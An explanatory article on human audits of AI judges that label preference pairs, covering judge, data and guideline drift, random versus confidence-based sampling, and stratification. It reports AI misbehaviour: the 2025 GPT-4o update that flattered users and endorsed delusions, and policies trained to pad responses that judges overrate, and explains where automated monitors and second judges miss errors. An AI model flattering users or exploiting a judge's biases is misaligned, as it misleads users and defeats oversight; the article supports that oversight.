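# Human audits of AI judges after deployment: detecting drift in the judge and in the data of preference pipelines

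## How a preference pipeline works and what can change in it

Developers of large language models often train them on comparisons. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, a reader marks the better one, and training makes responses like the marked one more likely. At first the readers were people, but many developers now use another AI model, largely because it costs less. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones.

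A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, one of them marked as better. A *preference pipeline* collects prompts, generates responses, labels the pairs and passes the labels to training or model selection. The *judge* is the AI model that labels the pairs, together with its prompt, rubric and settings. Before deploying a judge, teams normally compare its labels with human ones. That comparison can go out of date, so some teams continue to run an *audit*, in which people label a sample of pairs that the judge has already labelled and the team checks how often the two sets of labels match.

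### From one prompt to a new policy

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The pipeline collects the prompt, and the model being trained, called the *policy*, writes two responses. One tells her to check with a pharmacist first and explains why. The other is longer and friendlier, and mentions the risk only in its last line.

Both responses go to the judge. In Lee and colleagues' set-up, the judge's prompt starts with instructions, sometimes followed by a few worked examples, and then gives the two responses with a request to choose the preferred one. The researchers took the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" and rescaled them to sum to one, which gives a label such as 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second. Language models tend to favour the response in a certain position, so the researchers ran every pair twice,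 reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. The prompt, the scoring method and the averaging are all part of the judge, so a team that drops the averaging or rewrites the instructions has a different judge, even if the underlying model is the same.

The label usually goes next to a *reward model*, a second model that learns to give any single response a score. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to preferences like this:

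P(A is better than B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here r is the score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that A is the better response, and a two-point lead for A means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the labelled winners tend to score higher, and reinforcement learning then changes the policy so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimization, described in the survey *Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025), skips the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Both methods produce a new policy, which writes the responses for the next round of pairs. The label on the ibuprofen pair therefore slightly affects what the judge will compare next month.

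### What approval at launch measures

The usual test of a judge is *agreement*, the share of pairs on which the judge and the human label choose the same response. Lee and colleagues converted each soft label into a single choice, scored it 1 if it matched the human choice and 0 otherwise, and averaged the scores over samples of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. The *launch baseline* is the agreement a team records when it approves the judge.

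Take an invented company whose pipeline labels 100,000 pairs a week. At launch its figures look like this:

| Kind of prompt | Pairs a week | Agreement at launch | Pairs where judge and human agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 70,000 | 0.80 | 56,000 |
| Coding | 20,000 | 0.76 | 15,200 |
| Health advice | 10,000 | 0.70 | 7,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.782 | 78,200 |

The launch baseline is 0.782. The company can afford to have humans audit 600 randomly chosen pairs a week, or 0.6% of all pairs.

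How well the 0.782 generalizes depends heavily on the data. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran the same judges over several sets of pre-labelled pairs. The judge Qwen3-32B chose correctly on 0.769 of the pairs in one set, 0.688 in another and 0.678 in a third. No judge in the study was best on every set.

Agreement also depends on how a team picks its test pairs. For the summarization task, Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human annotator had been highly confident, and these are easier to judge. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models of that year, gives a safety reward model's accuracy as 94.3% where annotators called one response significantly better and 55.3%, not much above chance, where they called it negligibly better or were unsure. A company that sets its baseline on clear-cut pairs and then audits ordinary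 traffic will see agreement drop in the first week simply because the pairs are harder.

A launch baseline belongs, then, to one judge, one body of data and one human standard, and each of them can change after approval.

| Change | What it is | Common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge drift | The judge labels the same pairs differently | The provider's new model version; an edited judge prompt or rubric; new settings |
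| Data drift | Different prompts or responses reach the judge | New users, languages or tasks; a policy that training has changed |
| Change in the human standard | Reviewers count something else as the better response | Revised guidelines; new reviewers; changed habits |

Usage varies in the literature. *PromptOps* (2026), for instance, uses "judge drift" for a fixed judge that loses agreement because the cases it evaluates change. In the table's terms, this is mostly data drift.

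### Judge drift

A team that reaches its judge through a provider's interface does not fully control which model answers. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested twelve judges on student essays and noted that several of the model names were aliases, which a provider can later point at a different model. One of the twelve became unavailable partway through the study when its provider restricted access to it as a legacy model. An unannounced swap is harder to notice than a missing judge because answers keep arriving as before. *MOSS* (2026), on a production system that monitors search and recommendations, lists such swaps as a long-term risk.

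The effect of a new version on the labels is harder to predict. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that the two models in each pair differed in severity, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five pairs.

If a judge scores each response separately and the pipeline labels the higher-scoring one as better, lowering both scores by the same amount doesn't change the label. Labels are affected when a new version of the judge reorders responses or stops distinguishing between them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same fixed set of research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was mainly more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2, the successor of 3.1, gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 86% of all possible pairs tied. A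 pipeline that compares scores would get no label from a tie, or an arbitrary one. The model still wrote a specific, sensible rationale for each proposal, so a reviewer who read only the rationales would have found nothing wrong.

Both studies concern scores for single texts. The closest test to preference labelling is by Yang and colleagues, who replaced the judge on fixed pairs and found smaller changes. Between neighbouring releases of the MiniMax models, accuracy differed by at most 0.022, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant. Still, at the example company, a difference of 0.022 would be a net change of 2,200 correct labels a week. The net change can also hide larger ones, since a new version that corrected 3,000 labels and introduced 3,000 new errors would have the same accuracy as the old one but train the policy on different labels.

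Teams control the judge's prompt and often treat edits to it as routine maintenance. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, which Yuchen Zhu of Shanghai University presented at a workshop of the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, examined such edits using a fixed set of model outputs. Three judge models, each from a different provider, scored eight outputs from each of the other two providers, making six judge-provider combinations. Each output was supposed to have three sections, and the maximum score was 10.

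Zhu first varied how plainly the prompt to the responding model asked for that structure. When the request was explicit, 8 of 48 outputs broke the format. When it was only implied, 34 of 48 did, and the mean score fell from 7.69 to 2.75. In a preference pipeline, this would be data drift, because the responses had changed. Zhu then kept the outputs fixed and changed only the judge's prompt. ChatGPT, scoring eight Gemini outputs, marked all eight as breaking the format under the first version of the prompt and none under the second or third. The mean score rose from 0 to 8 to 10.

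Eight outputs from one combination of models cannot establish the typical size of such an effect, and a format check is more brittle than a choice between two answers. But the result shows that editing the judge's prompt can reverse the verdict on every item in a batch. *MOSS* reports a smaller effect in production, where changes in prompt or response format moved the AUC of OpenAI's o3 as a judge by roughly 0.04, while GPT-5 and Gemini did materially worse under the same guidance. AUC measures how well scores separate good cases from bad, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. In an experiment in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a stricter scoring prompt disturbed the monitor meant to detect a decline in the product itself. Zhu advises teams to keep the judge's prompt at a fixed version and never to pool results across versions.

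### Data drift, and the policy's part in it

The simplest form of data drift is a change in the mix of prompts. Suppose the example company signs up a chain of clinics, and health prompts grow to 20,000 a week while everyday chat shrinks to 60,000. If the judge is exactly as good at each kind of prompt as it was at launch, overall agreement still falls from 0.782 to 0.772.

A new language or task can also expose a weakness that the launch sample hardly tested. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reward model for Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger was biased towards English responses to Hindi prompts. Meta's engineers had to collect extra preference pairs to correct this. As long as Hindi is rare in the traffic, such a bias barely lowers overall agreement.

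Some judges remain reliable after deployment. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes weekly human checks of a deployed judge, which sampled newly added titles more heavily because the team expected drift there. During a large online trial, the judge stayed within the range of human disagreement in every weekly sample. The team still continued the checks because its catalogue, algorithms and users keep changing.

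The policy in a preference pipeline is also a source of data drift, and it changes because of the judge's own labels. This concern predates AI judges. The *Llama 2* team wanted its reward models to learn human preferences over the outputs of its own chat model in particular. It collected new human comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive policies as better reward models became available. It also scored responses with a second, more general reward model in case the first diverged from human preferences, but had not seen this happen.

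Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why a reward model might become less accurate as the policy changes. A reward model is an approximation that fits best on the responses in its training data. As the policy is trained, it produces different responses, for which a different approximation would be best. More pairs of the old kind do not help. Instead, they gave more weight to the old pairs whose responses the current policy would be likely to write, and retrained the reward model on them. For a small model that summarized Reddit posts, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as measured by a stronger reward model rather than human readers. Only part of the gain comes from the better reward model. In a single-run test, relaxing the penalty that keeps the policy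 near its starting point was enough to raise the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for the full method.

Nie and colleagues report the most direct recent numbers, from a live product with human annotators. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 chose the same response as the annotators on 0.725 of that month's pairs. Its agreement was 0.572, 0.558 and 0.575 on the October, November and December batches. On pairs from interactive chats, agreement fell from 0.608 to about 0.50, the rate expected from guessing. A model retrained on data through December reached 0.742 on the December batch. The drop is an upper limit on what the new policies caused, because user traffic and some of the questions put to annotators also changed over those months, and a model tends to do best on the batch it trained on. The same report describes how, for version 12, the reward model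 trained on user traffic predicted a win rate above 70%, but user engagement fell. The team blamed overfitting and now treats predicted win rates above 65% as unsafe.

All of this evidence concerns reward models, and it does not apply unchanged to AI judges. A general-purpose model used as a judge was never trained on the old policy's responses, so it cannot go stale in quite the same way. Lee and colleagues gave that as a reason to let the judge score responses directly during training. The remaining risk is selection. If the judge slightly overrates some feature, training on its labels will produce more of it. Length is the obvious candidate. All the judges that Yang and colleagues tested showed some bias towards padded responses, though the stronger ones showed much less. In Lee and colleagues' study, the trained policies wrote longer responses than the model they started from, whether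 the labels came from people or from AI. In the example, friendly, rambling answers like the one about ibuprofen would become more common, and so would the pairs that the judge gets wrong.

A judge does not necessarily get worse as its policy changes, at least over a short run on questions with right answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge's rewards with an answer key over 25,600 responses while a small Qwen model trained on those rewards. For all 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, and longer responses earned nothing extra. Health advice and everyday chat have no answer key, so only fresh human labels can show whether a judge gets worse on them.

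### Change in the human standard

Agreement between the judge and the human reviewers can also change because the reviewers' standard changes. Suppose the example company's medical adviser rules that a health response must state any drug interaction in its first sentence. The judge still labels the friendly answer about ibuprofen as better, as the reviewers did until last week. That label now counts as an error, although neither the judge nor the traffic has changed.

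Real guidelines change in this way. At Meta, Nie and colleagues revised the annotators' questions in response to online feedback, new features such as image generation, and failures they had noticed. After version 12 filled its responses with emoji, they adjusted the guidelines to reduce the number. Otherwise, they kept changes to a minimum so that labels from different months would stay comparable. They credit this with letting them train one reward model on old and new batches without conflict.

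Reviewers' standards can also shift while the written rules stay the same, as new people join and experienced reviewers grow stricter or more lenient. Sunkavalli points out that researchers in educational testing have documented such drift among human essay markers for decades.

The three kinds of change often happen together. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, weekly reviewers kept finding problems that the rubric did not mention and that might not have shown up in the agreement figures. The remedy was to change the rubric. A team that does this will usually rewrite the judge's prompt and the reviewers' guidelines at the same time, so if agreement moves the following week, either the judge or the human standard could be the cause.

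## Why random human review continues after the judge is approved

A preference label looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so someone has to read the pair to find an error. If a new version of the judge starts to favour the friendly, rambling answer about ibuprofen, the pipeline still receives one label per pair, at the usual speed and often with the usual confidence. The example company can pay people to read only 600 of its 100,000 weekly pairs, so the errors it finds depend heavily on how it chooses those pairs.

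### The case for random selection

Count a label as an error when it differs from the human reference label. For each pair, let E be 1 if the label is an error and 0 otherwise, and let S be 1 if reviewers see the pair and 0 otherwise. The error rate among the reviewed pairs is then

P(E = 1 | S = 1) = P(E = 1) + Cov(E, S) / P(S = 1)

The first term on the right is the error rate over all traffic, which is what the company wants to know. The second is bias, which is zero for a random draw because the draw uses no information about the pair. A rule based on the judge's output, such as its confidence, doesn't guarantee zero bias. The bias then depends on how the judge's errors relate to its confidence, which the company can learn only from human labels on the pairs the rule leaves out.

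Random selection need not be uniform. A team can sample health advice or low-confidence pairs more heavily, as long as every pair has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the team weights each result by the inverse of that chance. If some pairs can never be selected, the estimate isn't valid for the full set of pairs.

Suppose the judge flags 10,000 pairs a week as uncertain, and the company sends reviewers those pairs and no others. Then the provider updates the model. The judge does as well as before on the flagged pairs but mislabels a further 5% of the 90,000 unflagged ones.

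| Judge's confidence | Pairs | New errors | Seen by reviewers of flagged pairs | Expected in a random 600 | New errors expected in the 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as uncertain | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 60 | 0 |
| Confident | 90,000 | 4,500 | 0 | 540 | 27 |

The company pays for 10,000 human labels and finds none of the 4,500 new errors. A random sample of 600 costs 6% as much and should contain about 27 of them. At the launch agreement of 0.782, 600 audits would include about 131 disagreements even without the new errors, with a standard deviation of 10, so an extra 27 should be noticeable within a week or two. Reviewing the flagged pairs still helps correct doubtful labels before they reach training, but it doesn't measure the judge's performance.

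### When the sample contains no errors

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random audits contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at the 95% level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. For 600 audits, the bound is 0.5%.

With agreement near 0.78, every sample of 600 will contain disagreements. The bound is useful for rarer and more serious errors, such as a judge preferring an answer that omits a dangerous drug interaction. If a week's 600 audits find none of these, there could still be up to 500 in the full 100,000 pairs. Only about 60 of the audits would be health pairs, so up to 5% of health labels could have the fault. To lower the overall bound to 0.1%, the company would need 3,000 audits without such an error, which would take five weeks,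 and the judge and the traffic would have to stay the same throughout.

This assumes that pairs are drawn at random and that reviewers recognise errors when they see them. If reviewers check 10,000 flagged pairs and find no errors, the other 90,000 could still contain any number of errors.

### Sending only uncertain pairs to people

The example places all the new errors among the confident pairs, which is the worst case for this method. Real judges fall somewhere between that and the best case. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked a range of judges for a probability along with each choice. They used two public sets of preference pairs: RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct.

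Reviewing low-confidence items does catch many errors. JEV, a cheap judge that returns probabilities and no text, was right on 55% of items when its confidence was below 0.6 and on 98% when its confidence was 1. Only 21% of its errors on RewardBench and 12% on JudgeBench came with a confidence of 0.9 or more. The shares were 41% and 25% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 53% and 68% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A team that used Gemini as its judge and reviewed only pairs with confidence below 0.9 would therefore have missed more than half of the errors on both sets. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark labels, which the researchers found to be imperfect.

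A threshold that works at launch can also stop working later. On a third set, RM-Bench, JEV's error rate at a confidence of 0.9 or more was 1.5% when the better answer was written more elaborately, and 7.9% when the worse answer was written more elaborately. If training makes the policy's weaker answers more elaborate, confident errors will become more common, and people who review only uncertain pairs will not see them. Li and colleagues advise teams to set the threshold using about 100 labelled items from their own traffic. Those items have to include confident pairs, so even when this method is done well, people must review some labels that the judge was confident about.

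### Watching the judge's scores

Monitoring the distribution of the judge's scores takes no reviewer time and covers every pair. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends doing this with the process-control statistics that factories apply to their output. It also recommends regularly running the judge on fixed cases with known answers, and holding a formal review if people override the judge more than 15% of the time.

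A score monitor catches failures that change the overall pattern of the judge's output. It would have detected the nearly uniform scores of Mistral-Small 3.2, and it would catch a jump in ties, refusals or unreadable output. But it would miss the change if the old judge gave the pharmacist answer 8 and the friendly answer 6, and the new one gave them 6 and 8. The label would reverse while the distribution of scores stayed the same. A team could instead track how often the longer response wins. A rise would show that something had changed, but not necessarily in the judge, because the longer responses might have become better.

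Average confidence is also an unreliable measure of a judge's accuracy. Li and colleagues had three judges check 200 general responses for made-up content without reference text. The judges agreed with the human labels on 54% to 56% of the responses, close to chance, while their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. If a pipeline's traffic shifted towards similar responses, the judge's confidence could stay high while its labels became nearly useless.

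Some monitors measure consistency instead of accuracy. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) counts how often a judge's preferences form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The count needs no human labels, and a high count indicates a real fault, because contradictory labels give the policy contradictory training. The study found that this kind of stability and accuracy do not always go together. For example, a judge that always picks the longest response would never produce a cycle, even though the longest response is not always the best.

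### Comparing the judge with a second AI judge

A second judge can label all 100,000 pairs for far less than people would charge. If its version is fixed, a sudden rise in disagreement between the two judges is good evidence that the first judge or the traffic has changed. Li points out a problem with monitors built this way: if a provider can update the second judge too, the rise may only mean that the second judge has changed.

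The larger problem is that two AI judges often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different providers, on 400 RewardBench pairs. The judges were right on about 92% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When two judges both choose the wrong response from a pair, they agree, so at these rates comparing two of them would miss roughly 60% of each one's errors. On a set of safety preferences, the three were right on only 71% of pairs, and the correlation was 0.60.

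A second judge that is very different from the first may be too inaccurate to help much. The errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small judges were right on just 66% of the pairs. If a frontier judge and a small one disagreed, the frontier judge would be wrong only about one time in six. A stronger second judge may not help either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

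The overlap may be greatest for confident errors, which matter most here. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined how three ordinary AI judges had scored the items on which JEV and a similar model, Perplexity's Decider, made their most confident errors. The other judges gave the same wrong answer as JEV 96.0% of the time and the same wrong answer as the Decider 86.5% of the time. If the errors were independent, the answers would have matched about half the time. The task was scoring against a rubric rather than choosing between responses, and most of JEV's confident errors fell on items where the human raters had disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. Even so, checking with another model would rarely have flagged them.

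The clearest case of a shared blind spot comes from Rwanda. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) compared five AI judges with six Rwandan clinicians on a random sample of 524 query-response items based on questions from community health workers. Each question had up to five AI answers and one from a clinician, for about 3,000 responses in all. Clinicians and judges scored each response from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, possible harm and understanding of the local context. The researchers called a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

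The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, met that standard on 4 of the 11 criteria, and a weighted jury of three models met it on 5. No judge or jury met it on "Potential for Demographic Bias", because nearly all the judges gave nearly every response a perfect score and the clinicians did not. Chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.53 between pairs of judges but only 0.22 between a judge and a clinician. Comparing the judges only with each other would therefore have made them seem better than they were.

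The study scored single responses, used one simple prompt and tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so its counts are weak evidence about a current judge in a preference pipeline. General harshness or leniency, which accounted for many of the mismatches, would also largely cancel out when a judge compares two responses. But if a judge gives every response full marks on demographic bias, that criterion can never affect which response wins. The labels would then not train the policy to avoid such bias, and a second judge with the same gap would not detect the problem.

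### Waiting for users to complain

Users notice some failures that tests miss. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the problem, including some of the model supporting delusions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

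OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company had not caught the model's sycophancy earlier. None of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage figures suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data, which it later called the wrong decision.

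User feedback probably contributed too. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People who enjoy flattery don't complain about it, so a team that waits for complaints will hear late, or never, about faults that users like.

OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that none of the metrics had been designed to measure, although they were not auditing a random sample and OpenAI does not describe an AI judge labelling preference pairs. An audit might have missed the problem, since a reviewer asked only which answer is better may also prefer the flattering one. Reviewers of a random sample can notice such problems too if they have somewhere to write them down. The weekly reviewers in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*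 also read explanations that the judge had passed without revision, which they might never have seen through complaints or a queue of flagged items.

Complaints also arrive slowly in a preference pipeline. Users never see the labels, only the policy trained on them. By the time they object, the labels may have been used in several rounds of training. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback. But the developer of a product with a few thousand users may not learn of a fault in its health advice until someone has followed that advice.

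### How much a small loss of agreement matters

An audit that can detect a fall of a few percentage points in the judge's agreement with people is worth paying for only if a fall of that size affects the policy. There is little direct evidence on this. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2, Google's 2023 model, label summaries using two different judge prompts, which gave 76.1% and 78.0% agreement with people. They trained a policy on each set of labels. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on the 78.0% labels to those from the other policy 59% of the time, or about 55% after a correction for length.

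That is a large effect for a difference of 1.9 points, but it is based on only two policies, and the researchers call for more experiments. The reward model trained on the better labels also matched human preferences less often than the other one (74.2% against 77.9%), so agreement at one stage of the pipeline did not predict agreement at the next. The prompts may have changed the kinds of mistakes the judge made, not just reduced their number.

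Hossain and colleagues found no such sensitivity in a newer test. They trained small policies by direct preference optimization on two sets of filtered labels, one with 24.9% wrong and the other with 20.5%. The two policies were equally accurate at telling good responses from bad. In a separate experiment, they corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training labels. The gap in reward between good and bad responses shrank from 1.06 to 0.64, 0.59 and 0.42 respectively, but accuracy showed no statistically significant change. These models had only 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and no one read their responses, so the result does not contradict Lee and colleagues'. Still, it means that no one can yet estimate from a drop in agreement how much the policy's quality will fall.

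The type of error probably matters as much as the number. Scattered mistakes mostly weaken the training signal, but mistakes that consistently favour padding train the policy to pad. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found that judges with similar overall scores could differ substantially in how often they wrongly passed or wrongly failed a citation, and argued that this would shape what reinforcement learning rewards. A random audit collects pairs on which the judge and reviewer disagreed, so the team can see whether the errors favour a particular kind of response.

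### Noisy, slow and sometimes mistaken reviewers

Human judgments are an imperfect standard. In the summarization data that Lee and colleagues used, human annotators agreed with one another on an estimated 73% to 77% of pairs, slightly below the judge's 78% agreement with people. In the Rwanda study, clinicians favoured answers written by fellow clinicians more strongly than any AI judge favoured answers from its own model family.

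Audits can still detect a change in agreement when reviewers make mistakes, as long as their error rate is steady. If reviewers pick the wrong response on 10% of pairs, independently of the judge, a true fall of 4.5 points in agreement appears as a fall of 3.6. The team then needs more audits to be sure the fall is real. It can also estimate reviewer error and correct for it. Bias that the judge shares with the reviewers is a worse problem, because more audits won't reveal it.

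Sometimes the judge is right and the reviewer is wrong. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes a GPT-4o judge that caught clinical errors human reviewers had missed, such as a drug wrongly included among asthma medications. This is a good reason to have a second expert look at disagreements before counting them against the judge, but the team still has to draw pairs at random to find those disagreements. On questions of taste, such as how friendly a chat response should be, the pipeline is usually meant to learn human preferences, so it is hard to say what it would mean for the judge to be better than the reviewers.

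Human review is slower than automated monitoring. Automated monitors are better for catching an abrupt failure that ruins a day of the judge's labels, so a team should run them alongside human review.

The cost is moderate if the team uses experts only for the pairs that need them. Lee and colleagues estimated that one human comparison of two summaries costs $0.67, so 600 audits a week would cost about $400. Rwandan clinicians received about $9.17 for each response they scored on 11 criteria. At that rate, 600 items would cost about $5,500, but the 60 or so health items would cost $550. For comparison, GPT-6 Astra cost about $12 per 1,000 judgments in Li and colleagues' tests, so judging all 100,000 pairs would cost roughly $1,200.

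### When an audit is not worth its cost

A team may not need a later audit if it labels one fixed batch of pairs, controls the judge's version, and tested the judge on a random sample of that batch. The launch test then covers everything the judge will label. Coding and mathematics pairs need few human reviewers when tests or answer keys can settle them, although someone should occasionally check the tests.

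Narrow tasks with explicit criteria justify a smaller audit. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians when a judge sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories. Undetected errors are less likely with such a judge than with one that chooses between two chat responses, but agreement could still fall if the model version changes.

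Very small audits can be worse than none. With 30 random pairs a week and agreement near 0.78, the standard error is about 7.6 percentage points, so the weekly figure will swing widely even if nothing has changed. The team can pool several weeks of results, which delays any warning, or spend the money on a larger check whenever it changes the judge. The audit is useful only if some result would lead the team to pause training, relabel pairs or replace the judge.

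## Choosing which pairs to audit

Random selection need not be uniform, so the example company can choose how many of its 600 weekly audits go to everyday chat, coding and health advice. Unless the split is extreme, it barely affects the estimate of overall agreement, but it matters a lot for detecting a problem in a small part of the traffic.

### Drawing the sample

1. **Define the population.** The company lists every pair the judge labelled that week. If the pipeline discards some pairs before training, for example because the judge was unsure, the company has to decide whether to list them. With them, the audit measures the judge. Without them, it measures the labels that reach training.
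2. **Assign every pair to one stratum.** A *stratum* is a group of pairs, defined before sampling, from which the company draws a set number of audits. It can use anything known before a person labels the pair, including the judge's own label. "Pairs that reviewers find hard" can't be a stratum, because nobody knows which they are until the reviewers have finished.
3. **Fix the number of audits in each stratum** before the draw.
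4. **Draw at random within each stratum.** The first 60 health pairs on Monday morning are not a random sample of the week's health pairs.
5. **Record each sampled pair's selection probability**, which is the number of audits in its stratum divided by the number of pairs there. For 60 audits out of 10,000 health pairs, it is 0.006. The company should store this with the pair, because it may be impossible to reconstruct after the strata or the traffic records change.

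If a reviewer skips a pair, the company should record it as missing. Replacing it with another pair would bias the sample towards pairs that are easy to review.

Some pipelines produce many pairs from one prompt. Nine responses to a prompt make 36 pairs, and a judge that misinterprets the prompt may get most of them wrong. A company auditing such a pipeline should draw prompts first and then one pair from each. Otherwise the sample will contain less information than the same number of pairs from different prompts.

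Many teams already have software that picks examples for people to label, but it is usually designed for active learning, not for estimating agreement. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) distinguishes active learning, which chooses the inputs that will best train a predictor, from methods for estimating an average, which draw inputs at random with known probabilities. Labels from an active-learning tool can't give an unbiased estimate of agreement unless the tool also draws at random and records each input's probability of being drawn.

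### What to stratify by

| Stratify by | What it can reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Kinds of prompt on which the judge is weak | Someone or something has to classify the prompts |
| Language | Weaknesses that low traffic would hide | Each language needs its own reviewers |
| Judge version | The effect of a new model, prompt or rubric | A provider may change the model without notice |
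| Policy version | Whether the judge can handle a newer policy's responses | The prompts may have changed at the same time |
| Judge confidence | Errors the judge makes confidently | A new judge may use the confidence scale differently |
| Length difference | A preference for padded responses | The longer response is sometimes better |
| Recency | Trouble with new topics, features or users | "New" needs a fixed definition |

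Dividing pairs by task is usually the most useful place to start. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, used GPT-3.5 to label preference pairs for training a chat model. People then checked 500 random pairs from each main category of prompt. Leaving out ties, the judge was right on 78.05% of pairs for open questions, 55.55% for mathematics and 48.13% for multiple-choice questions, which is slightly worse than guessing. Its overall accuracy of 58.60% does not show how much its performance varied by task.

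The researchers also used the breakdown to improve the judge. On problems with a right answer, the judge often could not find the answer itself and favoured the more detailed, better-presented response. They gave it the standard answers and had it check each response's final answer before comparing the reasoning. Accuracy rose to 82.21% on multiple-choice questions and 80.0% on mathematics.

The study measured how labelling errors affected the trained policy, which few others do. Reviewers preferred the responses of the policy trained on the original labels to those of the model it started from (a win ratio of 58.13%). But they judged only 58.33% of the policy's responses satisfactory, down from 62.92% before training. A policy trained on the improved labels reached 65.00%. The test had 240 prompts, so the drop was 11 responses. Each category had only 20 prompts, so a single response changes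 a category's result by 5 points, and the results by category are too noisy to show which labelling errors caused the drop.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but newer judges are also less accurate on some kinds of item than on others. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested judges on an accuracy-classification task. At their default settings, GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were right on 96.7% and 96.5% of all items, but on only 60.3% and 70.2% of the ambiguous ones. Two judges with almost the same overall accuracy can therefore differ by about ten points on ambiguous items. Preference labelling is a different task, but preference data probably contains a larger share of ambiguous items.

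A judge's agreement with humans doesn't always depend on the task. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) compared a GPT-5-nano judge with human annotators on which of two answers was more helpful. Agreement was 62–78% on engineering questions and 62–80% on cooking questions. But each domain had only 60 items, too few to rule out a ten-point difference.

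One reason to stratify by language is that judges have shown language bias in practice. For example, Meta found that its reward model was biased towards English responses on Hindi prompts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared AI judges with each other across several languages. The judges' agreement on whether a response to a prompt about violence was a refusal was fairly stable, but their agreement on cultural sensitivity was much weaker and varied with the language. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't measure how often the judges match people, but when judges disagree on a criterion, at least one of them must be wrong.

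Stratifying by version helps when the judge or policy changes during an audit period. If the provider updates the judge on a Wednesday, the company should split the week at that point, because a weekly average would mix two judges. In one of Li's drift-monitoring experiments, replacing a Gemini judge with a newer one raised the average score on every rubric, by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company should likewise separate pairs by policy version when the judge receives pairs from an old and a new policy in the same week.

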